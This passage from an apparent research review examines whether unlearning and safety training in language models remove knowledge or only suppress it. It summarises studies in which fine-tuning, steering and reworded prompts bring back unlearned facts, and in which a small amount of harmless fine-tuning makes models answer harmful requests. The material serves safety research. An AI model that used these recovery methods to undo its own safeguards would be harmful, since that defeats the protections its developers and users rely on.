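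The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, and questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but tested them as multiple-choice questions, so that success would not depend on one format. They measured recovery as

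$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning}}$$

with both accuracies measured on the held-out facts. For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material. Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. Even when RMU was so strong that accuracy on other material dropped to 25%, much of the knowledge of dates came back.

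The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing among four options gives 25%. If the original model scored 70%, recovering 88% of that would mean a score of 62%, which is still 82% of the original model's advantage over guessing. If methods designed to remove knowledge leave this much behind, ordinary preference training is unlikely to remove a capability the model already had, especially since it usually aims to keep the model close to the reference model.

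The result was different for facts the model had learned more recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on randomly generated names and birth years before unlearning them. Recovery remained high after RMU but was below 35% with the other two methods. As a control, they applied the fine-tuning used to test recovery to a model that had never learned any of the birthdays, and its accuracy on the held-out ones reached at most 31.2%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a 35% recovery rate would mean an accuracy of about 34%, close to the control's, so these two methods may have removed almost everything the test could detect.

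Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easier to reverse, but they tested only one dataset of fine-tuned information. An earlier version accidentally contained a few duplicate names with different birthdays. The test did recover the unlearned information with that version, so small flaws in the data can change the conclusion.

The researchers also checked whether their test could find knowledge they had hidden themselves. They taught the model birthdays while freezing the second half of its layers, as Roger had done in one phase of the password experiment. They then froze the first half and trained the model to unlearn some of the birthdays, so the layers that had learned them could not change. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35% but rose to 83% after fine-tuning on others. The test can still fail if a model hides each fact in a separate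 way, because restoring some facts would not restore the rest. Low recovery is therefore weaker evidence that knowledge was removed than high recovery is that it was suppressed.

Researchers could also use the birthday data to test whether a model learns from rejected answers, by adding one control. Deeb and Roger's never-exposed model got only the final fine-tuning. In the new control, they could first use gradient ascent or NPO to lower the probability of birthdays the model had never learned, then fine-tune it on other birthdays as before. If its accuracy on the first set rose clearly above 31%, the model would have learned those birthdays from text that training had only made less likely.

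### Questions and wording that bring answers back

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, looked for ways to recover answers without fine-tuning, which changes the weights. They applied six versions of gradient ascent, NPO and other unlearning methods to three models. After unlearning, the words in a question that had mattered most for the correct answer had less influence on the models' output. Emphasizing those words in the prompt restored an average of 51% of forgotten answers about news articles, 31% about the Harry Potter books and 54% about hazardous biology. Sampling several answers to the original question restored 34%, 15% and 31%.

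Since the weights stayed the same, the models cannot have relearned the answers. However, the main experiments had no retrained model for comparison, and the researchers tried several versions of each prompt. These limitations matter most for the multiple-choice biology questions, because a model that is guessing has a good chance of being right at least once in several attempts. The study gives stronger evidence that some answers survived than of how many did. Longer training made recovery harder in some cases, but it also made models produce irrelevant or meaningless answers, which is the dilemma the title refers to.

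*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) recovered unlearned knowledge by shifting a model's internal activations. The researchers derived the shift from authors whose details the model was supposed to keep, to avoid giving the unlearned facts back to it. The method worked after unlearning with DPO, gradient ascent and NPO, which the researchers interpret as evidence that unlearning acts more like suppression than removal.

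Even harmless fine-tuning can bring back unlearned facts, an effect called benign relearning. In one earlier study, a model reproduced a forgotten Harry Potter passage after training on general descriptions of the characters. The BLUR benchmark study attributed the effect to shared subject matter. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that BLUR's comparison was unfair because the datasets closest in topic were often larger, so the model trained on them for more steps. When they gave every dataset the same number of steps and counted the best result, most of the advantage of the closely related datasets disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, meaningless filler text restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

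Yoon and colleagues then used TOFU to separate the effects of topic and sentence structure. The models had to forget the full names of ten authors, which they had previously given when asked to name an author from a birthplace and date of birth. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same authors. The second contained questions with the original sentence pattern that asked for the full names of different authors. Fine-tuning on the second set consistently restored more of the forgotten names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set restored none, while the second restored them within a few updates.

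This is good evidence that the names were still in the weights. The fine-tuning set that worked contained none of the forgotten names, and the researchers counted an answer only if it gave the full name exactly. If fine-tuning had taught the names again, the questions about the same authors should have worked better, because they often contained those names.

Their explanation is that unlearning mainly made the model less likely to begin a familiar sentence, and that questions about other authors made that sentence likely again. The answers share a template, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by a name. As unlearning continued, the loss on the template rose more than the loss on the name. This matches the uneven case in the theory of gradient updates, where a few tokens account for most of the fall in probability.

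The researchers then paraphrased the forget set so that the answers no longer depended on a single template. Unlearning now pushed down names and templates about equally, and after 50 steps the names did not return in their test. The average score on authors the model was meant to remember was also higher, at 0.31 instead of 0.16. Preference datasets usually contain more varied prompts than TOFU, but many safety datasets pair harmful answers with refusals that begin similarly. Yoon and colleagues report that safety training with methods such as DPO was far more vulnerable to this kind of relearning than the unlearning methods were.

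### How close some models come to retraining

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, audited 398 publicly available models that had undergone unlearning on TOFU. They asked questions that pointed to a forgotten author without containing the answer, and kept only the cases in which the model did not reveal the author's name. They then translated the activations in the middle and late layers into words, to see whether part of the name was among the ten most strongly indicated tokens. If $A$ is the share of questions for which it was, the score is

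$$\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}-A_{\text{retrained}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{retrained}}}$$

A score of 0 means the name is no more accessible than in a model retrained without the author, and 1 means it is as accessible as before unlearning. The table gives results for five of the eight methods.

| Unlearning method | Models above the retrained level | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 85% | 0.62 |
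| RMU | 83% | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuning on "I don't know" | 100% | 1.00 |
| DPO with "I don't know" preferred | 87% | 0.59 |
| NPO | 46% | 0.00 |
| All eight methods | 85% | 0.69 |

Fine-tuning on "I don't know" left the names as accessible as before, which makes sense because that training doesn't penalize the true answer. NPO's median score matched the retrained model's.

To see whether the score predicts recovery, the researchers fine-tuned a selection of the models on some forgotten authors and tested them on others. They gave the retrained model the same fine-tuning. Models with higher scores recovered in fewer steps, with a rank correlation of −0.70 between score and number of steps. But the score was almost useless for predicting which facts would return. Song, Liu and colleagues suggest that unlearning mostly blocks a shared route for retrieving the facts, so fine-tuning on a few of them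 reopens it for many.

The settings mattered as much as the method. A separate test, in which researchers transfer activations between models, had identified some models as deeply unlearned and others as superficially unlearned. Among models trained with gradient ascent and a retain loss, fine-tuning recovered 80% of the forgotten items in the superficially unlearned models but only 2.5% in the deeply unlearned ones. For RMU, the figures were 70% and zero. One DPO configuration also had a recovery rate of only 2%, although the typical DPO model in the audit still had substantial access to the names. So training against an answer sometimes leaves little that these tests can recover.

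A low audit score does not prove that the names were removed. When the researchers added a penalty for accessible names to the unlearning objective, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of items that later returned rose from 28% to 39%. The training had made the names harder for the audit to detect without removing them from the models.

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, compared models by mixing their weights. If performance stays smooth along the straight line between two sets of weights, researchers often take this as a sign that the two models work in similar ways. On TOFU, only the model unlearned with NPO had such a connection to the retrained model on measures of forgetting, which fits the audit.

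Cheng and Amiri also followed the line from the original model to the unlearned one, using weights

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_{\text{original}}+t\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$$

as $t$ increased from 0 to 1. The models first stopped reproducing forgotten texts word for word, and only later became worse at answering questions about them. The researchers summarize this as "suppress first, unlearn later". The order describes positions on the line rather than stages of training, because training need not follow a straight path. Both measurements also depend on what the model writes, so the later stage could still be a more thorough form of suppression.

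The favourable results for NPO come from TOFU, where models learned the facts by fine-tuning shortly before unlearning them. Deeb and Roger found such facts easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Other tests of NPO, including some on TOFU, recovered much of the forgotten content. NPO can come close to the retrained standard under some conditions, but no comparable evidence shows that it does so for the older knowledge behind most harmful answers.

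### Copying behaviour into a fresh network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model that behaves as if it had never seen certain data has lost what it learned from that data. They trained one small language model on English and Korean text and another only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages, until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. For comparison, they trained a randomly initialized network to match the same outputs.

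All three models now behaved alike, but they responded differently to fine-tuning on Korean. The formerly bilingual model relearned the language quickly, while the fresh network learned it about as slowly as the English-only model did. The same happened when the unwanted ability was multiplication and division. The old weights must still have contained something useful that did not appear in the outputs, even after the model had learned to imitate a never-exposed model almost perfectly.

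Distillation, which trains a new model (the student) to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the teacher), may remove more than unlearning alone. The researchers first suppressed Korean or multiplication in a model with an ordinary unlearning method, then distilled that model into a fresh network. The student kept the wanted abilities but relearned the unwanted ones much more slowly than its teacher, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained from the start on filtered data. The results were weaker when unlearning had worked badly. For arithmetic, the unlearning method RMU had left its model with 62% accuracy on the wanted problems, compared with 80% for the best method.

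Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights only partly before repairing them through distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to replace, and $\beta$, unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO, scales the noise. More damage made relearning slower, but the repair took more computation. At its strongest, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation.

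The evidence is less conclusive for larger models and realistic content. With Gemma 2 2B and questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, the method slowed relearning but lowered MMLU scores by almost 5% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off between lasting removal and general ability. The researchers suspect they used too little distillation data, equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining text.

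Distillation should also help remove content that a model learned from rejected answers, if that content never appears in the teacher's outputs. But the student in these experiments learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, including the unlikely ones. If the teacher gave a rejected password abnormally low probabilities on the distillation text, the student could copy those probabilities and the information in them.

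## What returns after further fine-tuning

Organizations that use an aligned model often fine-tune it further on examples of their own work, which are usually harmless. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that such training can make a model answer dangerous requests it used to refuse, even when nobody intends this.

Much of the evidence about returning answers comes from models whose added safety training contained no rejected examples. So although these answers resemble those that safety training rejects, the resemblance doesn't by itself show that a model kept its rejected examples.

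### Losing refusals to 100 harmless examples

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, both as released and after extra SFT on either 256 or about 10,000 safety examples. In the larger set, GPT-4o wrote the refusals to harmful prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned every version on ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca, a public dataset. The table gives the share of harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark that drew an unsafe answer.

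| Model | Extra safety examples | Before | After 100 harmless examples | After 5,000 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | about 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% |

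Alignment with DPO didn't prevent the loss. One Llama model gave no unsafe answers after DPO, but after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples it gave them to 67.0% of requests, and after 5,000 examples to 67.9%. The loss also didn't depend on a few unusual examples in Alpaca. After fine-tuning on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety, the Llama models still answered more than half of the harmful requests.

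Guo and colleagues conclude that refusals are far more fragile than general ability. Their Qwen results after 100 examples support this, since the released model's accuracy on the knowledge benchmark MMLU fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%. But fine-tuning also did much more damage to the released Llama model's general ability. Its accuracy fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples, a loss of almost a third of its advantage over guessing, and to 28.0% after 5,000, barely better than chance.

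Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, is a gentler method and gives a clearer comparison. After LoRA training on 100 harmless examples, models gave unsafe answers to between 0.1% and 24.5% of requests, depending on the model version. After 5,000 examples, the released Llama model gave unsafe answers to 44.8% of requests but still scored 65.3% on MMLU, so it had stopped refusing many requests without losing much knowledge.

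### Bringing the refusals back

The damage was easy to reverse. After the model was fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, training it on ten safety examples brought its rate of unsafe answers back to zero. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

Starting the model's answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also recovered some refusals, without changing the weights. This cut unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9% for the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the one with 10,000.

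These results suggest that the models kept the ability to answer harmful requests through safety training and the ability to refuse them through harmless fine-tuning. Small updates determined which behaviour appeared. DPO had likewise left GPT-2's toxic value vectors almost unchanged.

The evidence that refusals persisted is weaker than it looks. A capable chat model might learn to refuse from ten examples even if it had kept nothing from its earlier safety training, and Guo and colleagues had no comparison model without that training. They also don't report how often the recovered models refused harmless requests. Any model trained on many apologies may continue an opening apology with a refusal. But the same opening worked much better after 10,000 safety examples than after 256, which suggests that some of the earlier training had survived.

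A refusal opening does not always prevent a harmful answer. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model on harmful examples. For 32 requests, the model gave a refusal opening a probability of at least 90%, yet in 22 of these cases it went on to write harmful content.

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, restored safety lost in fine-tuning without using any safety examples. They subtracted the weights before fine-tuning from those after it, split the difference into components, and added only the largest components to the original weights. The result suggests that the part of the update that taught the new task can be partly separated from the part that damaged refusals. However, the repair starts from the original aligned weights, so it doesn't show that the fine-tuned model still contained the lost refusals.

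### The routing explanation

Guo and colleagues propose that alignment works like routing. The model learns about harmful content in pretraining, and safety training connects its recognition of a harmful request to a refusal. Later fine-tuning on harmless data disturbs this connection in the last layers.

They support this account by converting the residual stream after each layer into token scores. In the fine-tuned model, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores of compliance words rose earlier and higher. This is reasonable evidence that a refusal signal remained.

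They also measured how sensitive refusals were to small changes in the weights. If $\epsilon$ is a small change to the aligned model's parameters, its effect on refusal behaviour is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\epsilon^{\top}F\,\epsilon$$

where $F$ is the Fisher matrix, which the researchers estimated from the gradients of refusal texts. Its largest eigenvalue gives the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. After 100 harmless examples, this eigenvalue had increased 11.2-fold in one part of the last layer's MLP. For a comparison task, answering science questions, it had increased only 1.2-fold.

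This increase could result from the loss of refusals rather than cause it. The gradient for a text is generally larger when the model assigns that text a low probability, so refusal gradients should grow once the model stops refusing.

In another test, copying the aligned model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusal words. But only a normalization step and the conversion to token scores follow the final layer, so copying its state would transfer nearly all of the preference no matter where in the network the change began.

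The evidence in *When Safety Routing Breaks* is thus stronger for the claim that refusals are easy to lose and restore than for the claim that a specific pathway in the last layers is responsible. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes that safety has separate directions in the weights and reports the same pattern in a small Llama model after safety training with DPO.

### How much the wording of refusals matters

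Studies differ on how much fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that LoRA fine-tuning on school mathematics problems weakened refusals substantially, though less than training on harmful examples did. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) suggest in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that refusals are fragile because they are formulaic. Half of Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with the words "I cannot provide information". In a controlled test, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, reaching nearly perfect overlap with the target text within roughly 100 steps. If a refusal is a stock phrase with little connection to the request, later training may overwrite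 it easily.

To test this, the researchers trained some models on standard safety data and others on more natural safety answers, which responded to the particular request. They then fine-tuned all the models on Alpaca. The table shows the rate of harmful answers before and after this harmless fine-tuning.

| Model | Safety training | Standard safety data | Natural safety answers |
|---|---|---|---|
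| Qwen2.5 7B | SFT | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B | SFT | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | SFT | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | DPO | 0.1% → 75.4% | 0.2% → 71.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | DPO | 7.6% → 48.5% | 3.5% → 45.8% |
| Alpaca 7B | DPO | 66.3% → 86.8% | 58.1% → 84.4% |

Natural answers gave better final results in every case, but after DPO the difference was only two to four percentage points. After SFT it was 16 to 19 points, although some of that advantage existed before the harmless training. Qwen's rate of harmful answers rose by 30 points with natural answers, compared with 26 with fixed refusals. The wording of refusals therefore seems to explain only part of their fragility.

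The three SFT models started from pretrained models rather than chat models, and their safety training contained no rejected answers. Yet after harmless fine-tuning, they gave harmful answers to 59–87% of requests. So a model can return to harmful answers even if it was never trained against any.

### A pull towards the pretraining data

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a more general explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that a model tends to return to the distribution it trained on most, and call this tendency elasticity.

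Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. If a model gives a text probability $p$, an ideal code can store it in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so better prediction means shorter files. Suppose one model compresses both a large pretraining dataset $\mathcal D_1$ and a small alignment dataset $\mathcal D_2$. When new data arrives, prioritizing the larger dataset can keep the total length down, because a small loss per token there adds more bits in total.

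Ji and colleagues derive a relation between the rates at which the two fits change as the amount of new data grows:

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\Big(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\Big),\qquad k=\frac{|\mathcal D_1|}{|\mathcal D_2|}$$

Here $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how well the model compresses each dataset, $l$ is the size of the new dataset divided by that of the alignment dataset, and $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the resulting changes in fit, the relation has a simple form, again up to a constant factor:

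$$|\mathcal D_1|\,\delta_1\approx|\mathcal D_2|\,\delta_2$$

If pretraining used two trillion tokens and alignment 20 million, further fine-tuning would change the fit to the alignment data about 100,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. Similarly, when two springs are joined end to end, the stiffer one stretches less under the same force.

The derivation assumes that the model trains on all three datasets at once. In practice, pretraining, alignment and later fine-tuning happen in sequence, and the order can matter a great deal. Ji and colleagues also assume that the datasets are independent and share a particular statistical distribution, which they name as the main limitation of the theory.

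The theorem also has a problem with its signs. The paper defines $\gamma$ as a constant minus the compressed length per token, so a higher value should mean a better fit. In the theorem, $\gamma$ rises for both datasets as new data arrives, but the paper interprets this as a worse fit. The conclusion that alignment deteriorates depends on the sign, although the factor $k$ does not.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three successive checkpoints during SFT and collected each checkpoint's answers to new prompts. They then trained later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers (backwards) and earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers (forwards). Training backwards gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, although in the closest comparison the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. They interpret this as resistance to alignment. But a later checkpoint has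 already trained on everything the earlier one saw, which may make the earlier one's answers easier to predict.

In the second experiment, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B trained first on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative examples for the same task. Their scores fell quickly at first and then levelled off. The scores fell faster in models that had trained on more positive examples.

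The models with the most positive training ended up with the worst scores, which Ji and colleagues take as evidence of rebound. Learning curves usually start steeply and flatten, and a model with a higher score has further to fall, but neither fact explains why these models ended up below the others. The extra training may instead have taught them more about the task, such as how to continue a film review, and so helped them learn from the negative examples.

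The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining, as the theory predicts. It also appeared on film reviews when the researchers used DPO for the reversal, and when they trained on negative reviews first and positive ones second. The last result shows that fast reversal is not specific to bad content returning.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues found that models trained on the same number of safety examples gave harmful answers at different rates depending on how those examples were written, so the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation.

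### Fast suppression and slow forgetting

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how long an ability lasts if fine-tuning only suppresses the behaviour. They used an artificial grammar in which every symbol could expand in several equivalent ways. They trained small models on the full grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of the expansions.

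The models soon stopped producing the missing expansions. But for orders of magnitude more training steps, they still represented those expansions much like the permitted ones and could use them in a prompt to predict what came next. This ability declined only after much longer training.

The researchers explain the two speeds by how updates add up. With the optimizer they used, each step moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate $\eta$. After $t$ steps in a consistent direction, the parameter has moved a distance proportional to $\eta t$. If the direction varies at random, the distance is proportional to $\eta\sqrt t$. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore

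$$t_{\text{consistent}}\propto\frac1\eta,\qquad t_{\text{random}}\propto\frac1{\eta^2}$$

The number of steps needed for suppression was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the number needed for the loss of internal representations was inversely proportional to its square. At one-tenth of the learning rate, suppression would take ten times as many steps and the loss of representations a hundred times as many. If this pattern holds, preference training should suppress abilities long before it removes them, because it often uses low learning rates and few steps.

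A similar pattern appeared in a model that learned English and French and was then trained only on English. It stopped writing French within 100 steps. When French text was added back to the training data soon afterwards, the model recovered the language immediately, but after longer training on English it relearned French much less readily. These models were trained only on permitted text, with no rejected examples, so the experiments show how an existing ability can survive suppression but don't test whether a penalty teaches anything new.

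### Three explanations for a fast return

If a model trained with DPO to refuse starts giving harmful answers after a little more fine-tuning, the capability may have come from pretraining, and DPO may only have suppressed it. The model may instead have learned the content from the rejected answers. Or it may have kept nothing useful and learned quickly from the new data, as any similar model would.

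When the later fine-tuning data is harmless, quick learning from that data is a less likely explanation for the content of the answers. A hundred ordinary instructions can make a model more willing to answer, but they cannot teach it a dangerous procedure that they don't contain. The model may still have learned the content quickly if the later data includes it, as in some tests of unlearning.

*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) describes the classical psychological idea of "savings", which means faster learning of something a person appears to have forgotten. Measuring savings requires a comparison, such as a learner who was never exposed to the material. *Lost but not erased* (2026) applies the idea to speech models that had lost their first language. The researchers counted how many training steps each model needed to reach a set accuracy in that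 language, and compared the results with those of models that had a different history.

To find out whether a model retains anything from its rejected answers, researchers would need to compare it with a never-exposed control, a model aligned in the same way but without those answers. After checking that both models refuse equally often, they would give them the same further fine-tuning. They would also fine-tune a third model that never acquired the capability, to measure how fast ordinary learning is. The table lists the expected result for each explanation, assuming no other applies.

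| Explanation | Aligned with the rejected answers | Aligned without them | Never had the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed prior capability | fast return | equally fast return | slow learning |
| Content learned from rejected answers | fast return | slower return | slow learning |
| Quick learning by any model | fast learning | equally fast learning | equally fast learning |

Nobody seems to have published the comparison between the first two models. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues come close, since they tested SFT models aligned without rejected answers and DPO models aligned with them, but the two kinds of model also started from different checkpoints. Guo and colleagues used both methods on Llama, and harmless fine-tuning led to similarly high rates of unsafe answers after either one. However, SFT and DPO differ in more than their use of rejected answers, and Llama's developers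 had already used preference training on the released model.

These studies make prior capability the simplest explanation for a general return of harmful answers, since such answers also return after safety training that used no rejected examples. The studies don't rule out a smaller contribution from rejected answers in models trained on them. Counting unsafe answers probably wouldn't reveal that contribution, because a model can give an unsafe answer using only what it learned in pretraining.

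Researchers would be more likely to detect such a contribution if they looked for a specific detail that appeared only in the rejected answers, such as Roger's passwords or the profession of the invented Brennan Holloway. To study what returns, they could train two models against different professions for Holloway, give both the same harmless fine-tuning, and then compare them.

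## Comparisons of models trained with and without bad examples

The best available evidence comes from coarse comparisons, because there is no direct comparison of models aligned with and without a certain detail in their rejected answers. In some, researchers varied how bad the rejected answers were or left them out. In others, they pretrained models from scratch with and without toxic text, dangerous biology or stories about misbehaving AI. In preference training, the preferred answers affected the model's performance more than the rejected ones did. In pretraining, the effect depended on the content. A moderate amount of toxic text made models easier to detoxify later, whereas removing text about dangerous biology made that knowledge much harder to restore.

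### Changing one side of the pair

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* derives the distribution that minimizes the DPO loss. Let $q^+(y\mid x)$ be the share of preferred answers to a prompt that are exactly $y$, and $q^-(y\mid x)$ the same share among rejected answers. If the two answers in a pair are independent of each other, the minimizing model is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{q^+(y\mid x)}{q^-(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

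With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer twice as common among the preferred answers as among the rejected ones gains a factor of $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, over an answer equally common in both. Changing the rejected answers should matter little if it affects only responses that are rare among the preferred ones, since their ratio of preferred to rejected frequency is usually small anyway. But those are the responses that matter for retention. The formula gives a probability of zero to a secret that occurs only in rejected answers, and a network could give it a probability near zero whether or not it has stored the secret.

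A second result concerns rejected answers that the model itself writes during training, while the preferred answers stay fixed. Early in training, every pair has a weight of about one half. Because a model's probabilities always add up to one, the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own samples:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0$$

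When the model writes the rejected answers itself, the pushes against them cancel on average. Training is then approximately SFT on the preferred answers, with a mild pull towards the reference model. The cancellation isn't perfect with a finite number of samples, but it is a reason to expect the model to retain less from its own rejected answers than from those written by others.

The experiments started from a Llama 3.1 8B model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. A reward model ranked five answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained on different combinations of these answers. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, for prompts from two public datasets.

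| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |

On UltraFeedback, replacing the best preferred answers with low-quality ones lowered the score by 10.7 points, while replacing the worst rejected answers with much better ones lowered it by 2.9. In a further test with a similar quality gap between preferred and rejected answers, better preferred answers raised the score by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Replacing only the rejected answers changed the score by 0.8 to 1.4 points.

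The researchers also trained without any rejected answers. SFT on the best answers reached 35.8 on UltraFeedback and 18.7 on Open Assistant 2, while DPO with the same preferred answers and self-written rejected ones reached 37.6 and 19.0. Rejected answers can matter more in other domains, as Cai and colleagues found in programming. These scores measure the quality of answers, not what a model retains, but they suggest that developers can be selective about rejected text with little loss of quality.

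### Human labels only for the bad answers

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, put the emphasis on the rejected side. They found that many preferred answers in safety datasets are themselves toxic, and they argue that people identify bad answers more reliably than good ones. Their method, distributional dispreference optimization (D2O), keeps the human-labelled rejected answer but replaces the preferred answer with $K$ answers from the model itself. In the version they tested, the loss for one prompt is

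$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Delta_\theta(y_i)-\alpha\,\Delta_\theta(y^-)\Big)$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_K$ are the model's own answers. With $K$ at 11 and both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at 0.1, this is the DPO loss with an average over eleven answers in place of one preferred log-ratio. The averaging limits the damage when one of the eleven is harmful.

In one experiment, researchers trained Alpaca 7B, an early instruction-following model, on about 14,000 prompts. A reward model scored the harmfulness of its answers, with lower scores meaning safer. Before this training, Alpaca scored 1.36.

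| Source of preferred answers | SFT, no rejected answers | DPO, with rejected answers | D2O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety dataset | −0.35 | −1.02 | |
| The model itself | −1.44 | −2.97 | −4.27 |

Adding the human-labelled rejected answers made the model safer with either source of preferred answers, although SFT and DPO also differ in other ways. Rejected answers had much less effect when there were no other answers to contrast them with. The score was −0.91 when the researchers removed the self-written answers from D2O, and 1.21 after plain gradient ascent on the rejected answers.

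Although D2O focuses on bad answers, it depended heavily on good ones. The model was instructed to behave morally when it sampled its own answers, and without those instructions its harmfulness score was 1.09, hardly better than before training. This fits the finding that preferred answers have more influence than rejected ones. The reward model that measured harmfulness came from the same family of safety data as the training examples, which may have favoured methods trained on those data. D2O also lowered the helpfulness score from −11.86 to −13.17, about as much as DPO did.

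### Toxic text in pretraining

A model has usually been trained on plenty of bad text before preference training begins. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues kept such text in pretraining but marked it. A classifier scored each sentence, and the researchers put a control token meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. The model learned to predict the tokens along with the sentences. To get acceptable text, users started each sample with the good token.

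With 124-million-parameter models trained on 3.3 billion tokens, this reduced the average toxicity of samples from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Removing the bad text from the training data also worked well, but on two of the three tasks, avoiding personal information and following a Python style guide, it reduced general ability more than any other method did. Unlikelihood training, which penalizes the model for predicting the tokens of unwanted text, greatly reduced toxicity but only slightly reduced the personal information in the models' output.

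Models trained with control tokens still learn the bad content. Korbak and colleagues trained their models to reproduce bad sentences after the bad token, so the token controls whether the model produces them. The warnings in *Negation Neglect* provided no such control, because the later questions didn't indicate which kind of text the model should draw on. This may partly explain why marking bad text worked for Korbak and colleagues but failed in *Negation Neglect*.

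In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive language, without labeling them as toxic. Before any further training, the model with 10% of its data from 4chan scored 49.5 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 41.4 for the model trained only on clean text. After DPO on general preference data, the model trained with 4chan posts was less toxic than the one trained without them.

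| Share of 4chan text | Toxicity after SFT | Toxicity after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 |

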